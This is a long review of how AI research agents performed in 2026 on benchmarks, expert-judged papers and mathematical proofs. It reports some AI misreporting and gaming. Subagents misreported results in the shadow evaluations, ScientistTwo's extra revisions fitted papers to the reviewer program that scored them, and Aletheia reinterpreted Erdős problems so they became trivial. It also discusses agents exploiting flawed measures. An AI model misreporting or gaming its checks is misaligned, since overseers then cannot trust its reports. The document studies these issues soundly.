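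The people also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per fault. More attempts give a better chance of a high score by luck. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance along a bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

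The study also used a language model to rate the novelty of the winning methods for two of the faults. The agents' methods scored 39 and 42, and the researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41. When the team required the agents to be more original, the novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. The more original method did much better in simulated conversations on one fault and worse on the other. A language model's ratings are an uncertain guide to novelty, but these are no evidence that the agents were less original than the researchers.

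### Whether the gains carried over

A method that only works where an agent developed it is of little use, so both teams tried the agents' methods in new settings:

| Study | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Checking mathematics | Both of the methods tried worked |
| Wen and colleagues | Checking computer code | One of the two worked |
| Wen and colleagues | Anthropic's production system, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain of 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance |
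| Chen and colleagues | A benchmark hidden from the agents | Improvement on all ten faults |
| Chen and colleagues | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Improvement persisted |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault | Improvement in almost every case |

The gains in the August study carried over better, perhaps because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. When the team let them optimise for only one, the improvement didn't generalise. The failure in Anthropic's production system was a single attempt with a method that was not the agents' best, and Wen and colleagues suspect they applied it poorly. But it shows that a high score on small models may not lead to any improvement in a real product.

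In a later experiment that was closer to production use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the final score, and full training also has to address problems beyond these ten.

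### What a score leaves out

In another FrontierCS 2 task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which data packet to send next. The score depended on the circuit's speed but not its size, so the fastest design, from Claude Opus 5.5, ranked first despite being the largest of the three that passed. An engineer might well prefer a slightly slower circuit that fits on a cheaper chip. The August alignment study checked that training had not damaged the models' mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but the training may have damaged other abilities.

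Some research cannot be scored adequately. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if agents are not trying to deceive anyone, their work on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. Success on ten faults that already have benchmarks does little to address this concern.

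Defenders of these tests can reply that much real development consists of improving a measurable result. Mang and colleagues say that in much of computer science research, a researcher takes over a working system, changes one part, and compares the new version with the published one on the same cases. AlphaEvolve did this kind of work when it found a faster kernel for training Gemini. If agents can beat published solutions on half of such problems in five hours, they can already do a valuable part of R&D, even if they rarely invent a new kind of method.

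The reply is convincing for problems that already have a good measure. Wen and colleagues expect people's work on alignment to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve without exploiting their flaws. They also question whether agents need research taste, since trying a wide variety of ideas may work as well as picking the best ones in advance. Whether it does depends on how much time and computing each attempt takes. In the August study, 150 attempts at 30 minutes each took about 75 hours of computing on one chip. If each attempt needs a month in a laboratory or a large training run, a team can make only a few, and somebody has to judge which ideas to try. TASTE, a benchmark in which models choose between research proposals, tests that ability directly.

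## Open-ended research judged by experts

When a research question has no agreed measure of success, experts have to judge the answer. Researchers have asked experts to judge AI systems' untested ideas, finished projects based on those ideas, and complete papers. The verdicts depend heavily on how much of the work the judges could see and how much of the problem people had settled beforehand.

### Ideas on paper

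Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a language model's research ideas with those of specialists. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one project proposal within ten days. All the projects were about new ways of instructing language models, for example to reduce bias or invented facts, because such projects need little computing power. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs.

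A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the style would not reveal who wrote it. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the two groups apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Another group of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source. The agent's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could easily explain both differences.

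The researchers may not have offered their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The agent therefore beat fairly ordinary ideas from good researchers. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats.

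### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Because a proposal can sound original and still produce poor results, a follow-up study had researchers carry out ideas from the earlier one. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea. Nineteen received a researcher's idea and 24 received one of the agent's. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

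| Score (1–10) | Researchers' ideas: before | After | Agent's ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The agent's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the agent's advantage disappeared, but not that the researchers' ideas were better.

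Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the results found that many methods barely helped, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with strong existing methods. The agent was also worse at planning a project that would fit into three months. Six of its ideas called for people to judge a model's output, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Reviewers had praised one of these proposals for its plan to consult native speakers, and reviewers of the finished project criticized it for having no manual evaluation. The main result still holds without those six ideas. The researchers working on the agent's ideas also spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), though reviewers rated the two groups equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

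Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so these scores are a poor guide to the ideas that agents produce now. The finding about judges will probably stay relevant for longer. An idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, so a high rating for an untested idea is weak evidence that the project will turn out well.

### Two unpublished questions

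In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Each group wrote down its main research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent tried to answer the question, and the original researchers graded its paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids contamination because the original papers are not yet public, and the judges have spent months on the same problem.

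One task was to find out whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when changes in the data made the predictions less accurate, and stay silent when the changes were harmless.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had $3,000 for the language model, additional money for computing, and full access to the web. They could request reviews from a separate agent and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The team extended the deadline from five days to six, repaired a fault in the harness, and asked for a more readable draft.

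The original researchers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). In the personality project, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, considered this measure weak and possibly circular. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

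Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents did not invent or hide results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported something, and the main agent caught the error each time. Kirgis and colleagues read through the logs and identified five causes of failure:

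- Poor judgement of what counts as publishable. The agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Their own reviews mostly came back as "weak reject", which was too generous.
- Little creativity once a plan had failed. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- Failure to start again. In the alarm project, the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, with more than 100 hours left.
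- Poor use of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for the language model. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- Drift from instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

To check whether the harness had caused the first agent's problems, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate on a larger scale. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts. But it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

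### How much two papers can show

Two rejections are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions, they would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is that both papers fell far short of the standard and that the same faults appeared in every run, including two earlier trial runs.

The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. One member of the core team had also co-written the original alarm paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity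 or got stuck on their first conclusions. They also published the reviews, the logs, and the agent's paper for the project that has since become public. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they call the findings tentative and say they want people who disagree with them on the core team of future studies.

The study has no human baseline, because nobody tested what a capable newcomer could do with the same question in six days. The original researchers spent months on their papers and used far more computing. A newcomer might well have failed too, but lack of time does not explain why the agents stopped exploring after a few hours or left most of their money unspent. The reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, which more computing would not have fixed.

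### Papers sent to blind review

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners. According to Scientific American, the system receives a general direction, such as finding something interesting about how AI learns. It then surveys the literature, proposes hypotheses, drops those that are not new, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews its own draft.

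The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in 2026. That account was the team's work, so its publication is not a second success for the system's research.

Several other systems have had papers accepted after review. According to Undark, reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, though people had contributed to them to varying degrees. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, though people helped prepare the manuscript.

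An acceptance shows that a paper satisfied a few busy reviewers, but it is a noisy measure of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Workshops also usually have lower standards than main conferences. Because papers are cheap to generate, a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted.

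*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports what happened to four research ideas given to a team of agents, including the three that failed during the experiments or the evaluation. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for research led by AI. The conference received 315 submissions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. AI reviewers cut them to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48.

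### ScientistTwo

A more recent system, described in *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), did much better. The team, mostly at Google, started from 107 papers accepted at three leading AI conferences. For each one, the system received the problem and the published code, and had to find a better method and write a paper about it. The team used Claude Opus 4.8 for the programming, along with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

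ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and generates ideas to fix them, with the most original first. It tests each idea on a small part of the data, then tests the promising ones on all of it. It combines lessons from the successes and failures into new ideas. Once it has a winning method, it removes one component at a time to find out which matter. Finally, it writes a draft, sends it to an AI reviewer, and runs further experiments to answer the criticisms. If the reviewer finds a serious weakness, the system changes the method.

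ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average. One problem that Nam and colleagues chose to describe in detail was to forecast a series of numbers by looking up similar stretches of past data. ScientistTwo separated slow trends from short ripples, learned how much to rely on the past data for each, and added a switch that turns the lookup off when it doesn't help. This was a sensible refinement, similar to those in many conference papers, and it reduced the average squared error from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%.

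Nine experienced researchers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by people. On a scale where 3 means equal and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo, they gave an overall score of 3.0. They preferred its choice of benchmarks and comparisons (3.5) and rated its methods slightly below those in the human papers (2.9). ScientistTwo had tried 38 problems, and the reviewers did not see papers on the five where it failed to make an improvement.

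The scores from AI reviewers call for more caution because ScientistTwo had revised its drafts using comments from one of them, ScholarPeer. ScholarPeer would have accepted 92% of the papers, while a second reviewing program that played no part in the revisions would have accepted 72%. In a test on 49 papers, the first round of revision raised the second program's acceptance rate from 49% to 73.5%, so answering the criticisms apparently improved the papers. After another round, ScholarPeer's rate rose from 80% to 94% while the second program's fell slightly, to 69%, so the extra round probably just fitted the papers to ScholarPeer's scoring.

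Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet match the papers that conferences single out as the best. They want future versions to go beyond "local algorithmic refinements" towards new theory.

### Why the same model did so differently

The shadow evaluations and ScientistTwo both used Claude Opus 4.8 and cost similar amounts, but one resulted in two clear rejections, while the other produced papers that experts rated on par with accepted work.

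| | Kirgis and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A research question | An accepted paper and its code |
| Measure of success | The agent had to devise one | The benchmarks in the paper |
| Harness | General-purpose | Fixed stages with a check at each |
| Time and cost | Six days; up to $3,000, plus computing | About two and a half days; about $3,800 in all |
| Papers that people judged | Both | 33 successes |
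| Judges | Researchers who had worked on the same question | Nine experienced reviewers |

The starting point probably matters most. An accepted paper comes with suitable data, fair comparisons, a score to beat and a problem that reviewers considered worthwhile. ScientistTwo could therefore discard an idea as soon as it scored too low, much as agents do in FrontierCS 2. The agent in the personality project had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and what result would be interesting, and its reviewer criticised those decisions.

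ScientistTwo's harness also makes up for some of the faults listed above. The harness itself moves the work from one stage to the next, so the agent can't skip exploration or stop after one idea. It keeps untested ideas in reserve and returns to them if the first ones fail. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents similar advice in written instructions, which the agents stopped following as the days went by.

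The judges also had different tasks. Someone comparing two finished papers may not notice that the question was easy, while a rival study's author knows which experiments would have been convincing. The difference in outcomes therefore can't be attributed to a single cause. Running ScientistTwo's harness on the two shadow questions, and having the same authors grade the papers, would help separate the effect of the harness from that of the task.

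### A community of 936 agents

In a larger experiment, the research platform alphaXiv hosted 936 agents from 35 laboratories between August and November 2026. People chose the broad themes, the models and the budgets, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, designed and ran the studies, and wrote them up. The agents produced 936 papers, all on computational topics, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Times Higher Education reports that the agents often corrected their own claims in public and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones.

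The organisers compared some of these papers with recent preprints by people. The blind judges were two AI models, as *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, makes clear. On 202 agents' papers and comparable human ones, they gave these average scores out of 10:

| | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
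| Claims supported by the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour may be partly an illusion, because a paper can look rigorous to a judge who reads only the text and still be wrong. Rerunning the code and examining the data to check important criticisms of the agents' papers changed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. These papers had already attracted serious criticism, so the error rate across all 936 papers is probably lower.

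The agents trailed humans on novelty by more than their scores indicate. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as "genuinely new", but the gap is very large, while the AI judges' novelty scores differed by only 0.4 points. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small, freely available models and make minor variations on existing benchmarks. Tight budgets may partly explain this preference, since such projects are cheap and easy to finish.

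### Staying close to existing work

Agents could produce good individual papers and still explore less of a field than people do. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) tested this with four agent designs and six language models. It used citations between papers to map areas of AI research, had agents repeatedly generate ideas in each area, and compared those ideas with human research. The agents' ideas were more tightly clustered and closer to the existing literature. They mostly recombined known methods and seldom raised new questions. The narrowing is consistent with the repetition in Si and colleagues' experiment, and it appeared even though many agent designs explicitly ask for novel ideas.

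In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models from other families reviewed each paper twice. They rated correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) higher than novelty (3.0 and 2.2). According to 19 of the 20 reviews, a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design. One model considered all five papers good enough for a workshop, and the other was less sure.

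If thousands of laboratories used the same few models to choose projects, many would work on the same questions, and this clustering could matter more than the quality of any one paper. A laboratory could try to reduce the overlap by giving its agents different starting points.

### How reliable the judges are

Experts often disagree about which ideas are good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66% for NeurIPS papers and 72% for ICLR papers, which reviewers can judge by their results.

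Averaging many reviews can reveal a difference that individual reviewers can't see reliably. Si and colleagues had more than 100 reviews for each group of ideas, enough to detect a 0.8-point difference in novelty. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share, and the execution study found that reviewers as a group had expected too much of the agent's ideas.

AI judges did no better in that experiment. The best agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time, and the reviewing agent from the first version of The AI Scientist agreed 43.3% of the time. These were 2024 models, but newer work has also found problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that rewriting a paper more persuasively, without altering its content, can change its AI review scores. That paper and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) both cite a 2025 comparison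 by Shin and colleagues, in which AI reviewers focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than experts did.

AI reviewers can still be useful critics. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the faults the experts found, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. They also rejected nearly every draft, and since both final papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

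### Tests of research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experts' choices on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

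The newer models are much better at mathematics and programming, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities. However, the test covers only one field, and its answer key is experts' opinions of proposals. Si and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that such opinions predict which project would succeed. A model could disagree with the experts and sometimes be right, but a score near chance is no evidence that it is using a better standard.

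Epoch AI ran a more practical test, published in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work on analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

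On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Kirgis and colleagues found similar faults in older models. Epoch AI wrote both the tasks and the standard, so another employer might have graded the work more leniently. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any harness that lets a model decide when its own research is good enough.

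## Results in mathematics and theoretical science

Checking every step of a mathematical proof exposes any false step, however well the proof is written, and computers can now do this checking. Between August and December 2026, AI systems settled several questions that specialists had worked on for decades. These results are the strongest evidence so far that agents can produce new work at an expert's level, although people chose the question in nearly every case.

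### Why mathematics suits agents

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from steps it has already accepted. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

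Lean checks proofs mechanically, so an agent can't get a faulty argument accepted by making it persuasive. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which several agents work on a proof independently. Each agent writes a proof with gaps, has Lean check it after every turn, and uses any error message to decide what to repair. It finishes when Lean accepts a proof with no gaps. Agents doing laboratory research get feedback that is slower and often ambiguous.

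Attempts can also be cheap. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agent needs only a computer and access to earlier papers. It can fail hundreds of times and still succeed if the checker recognises the attempt that works.

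Until recently, writing a proof in Lean was a huge job. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), teams of volunteers had to fill in the details of major proofs. Agents have removed much of this obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The formal proof is 13 million lines long.

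### The run that found the zeta-zero result

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, all lie on one vertical line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. By 2026 mathematicians had not proved this, but they had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

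Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Sumner's messages during the run were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic later sorted the subagents by what they had contributed:

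| Contribution | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Supplied ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first paper | 2 |

One of the two successful subagents worked for about three and a half hours on the night of 3 August. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the Claude that coordinated the run had told it to develop an idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. The subagent found that the idea did not work. It then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested, and concluded that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The other subagent raised this proportion to at least two thirds.

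The object was a quadratic form, a formula that assigns a number to each function in a chosen space. Zeros on the line give rise to directions in which this number is positive, and zeros off the line to directions in which it is negative. The rank of the form is the number of independent directions that affect its value. Claude used an inequality that bounds the rank by means of two totals. A standard inequality of this type says that if λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the form's eigenvalues (its sizes along its main directions), then

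rank ≥ (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For example, if the eigenvalues add up to 12 and their squares add up to 16, at least 144/16 = 9 of them are nonzero, even if nobody can calculate any of them individually. This kind of argument can show that many zeros lie on the line without locating them.

Most of what Claude used had already been published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros under the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had recently shown how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. ERA's success in genetics also came from combining methods that people had invented, but in this case specialists had been trying to raise the figure for decades.

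Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers for an earlier publication of it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the paper and condensed the proof into a short note for experts. Two outside specialists examined the paper. Claude and another employee wrote a version of the proof that Lean accepted. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method.

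### Famous problems from September to December

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles one official form of the problem, though Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people have in mind the version without an outside force.

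The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff did much of the work that Epoch AI's map puts in the Decide phase. The staff told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The proof took about 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost of "millions of dollars".

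The computer scientist Subhash Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems with many constraints, such as a long list of rules that each link two unknown values. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximate solution to such problems can be extremely hard to find. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October, along with hundreds of other results. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said that the proof introduces a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, and called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

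The same release included a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. Another result reduced the number of steps needed to multiply very large *n* × *n* matrices from about *n*^2.37 to *n*^2.25. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in November, after about six weeks of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. An expert therefore had a much larger part in this result than in the zeta-zero result, although Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math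 problems* quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the formal statement matched Riemann's, and ran several independent checkers. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

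In December, Anthropic published a much shorter proof about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of such a space while keeping straight lines straight. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator with a limit on how much it can stretch distances must map some smaller flat part of the space, other than the single point at the origin, into itself. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such part.

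Claude's five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem built on another AI system's work. The idea came from an OpenAI manuscript of 27 September that settled a weaker version of the problem, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November. Go Check Yourself separately rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three checkers, as described in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The audit also reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed Claude's argument and improved the presentation, which is closer to editing a paper than to inventing its method. In 2023, Per Enflo and C. W. Neville had posted preprints that reached the opposite conclusion, so those must contain errors, although Claude's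 paper does not locate them.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Gasarch (2026) gives this as the main reason for caution in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, so Lean would accept a one-line proof. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually far quicker than reading the proof, and outsiders read both the statement and the definitions for the Riemann hypothesis and the Hilbert-space result.

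A correct formal proof may also come with an unreliable explanation. Gasarch cites a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean version does not match the proof in ordinary language. The theorem would still be true, but mathematicians couldn't rely on the written argument to learn why.

Proof checkers also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a very short false proof of the theorem. Mathematicians reduce this risk by running proofs through several proof-checking kernels written in different programming languages, because such kernels are unlikely to share a bug.

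Lean also cannot show whether a proof contains a new idea. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge does not yet understand all of it either. Others have since shortened the proof to 300,000 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and specialists are beginning to follow the argument.

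Experts have made faster progress in understanding the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's October release also proved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported within two weeks that people had worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says it uses many ideas that people had considered but not managed to combine. He thinks the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis has completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of that proof is new theory and how much relies on existing techniques.

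### How often attempts succeed

Famous proofs show what AI systems can do at their best. For the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not reported how many problems it tried without success. Other projects have published counts:

| System | Problems | Number tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Problems in several areas of mathematics | 67 | 23 small improvements |
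| Aletheia, December 2025 | Erdős problems marked as open | 700 | 13 meaningful solutions |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Difficult Erdős problems | 68 | 2 solutions |
| OpenAI's internal model, autumn 2026 | Open problems across mathematics | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), which also reports that the system matched the best known result on another 36 problems.

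Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected in an online database. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 200 of Aletheia's answers were clear enough to grade and 137 of these were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were mathematically correct, but 50 relied on an interpretation that made the question trivial. Only 13 of the 200 graded answers (6.5%) solved the problem Erdős had posed. The proof checker Lean would also have accepted the 50 trivial answers if the agent had been free to write the formal statements as well as the proofs.

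*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) prevented this by giving every system the same fixed statements in Lean. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. That rate is low, but the whole set would cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. The budget was far smaller than what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

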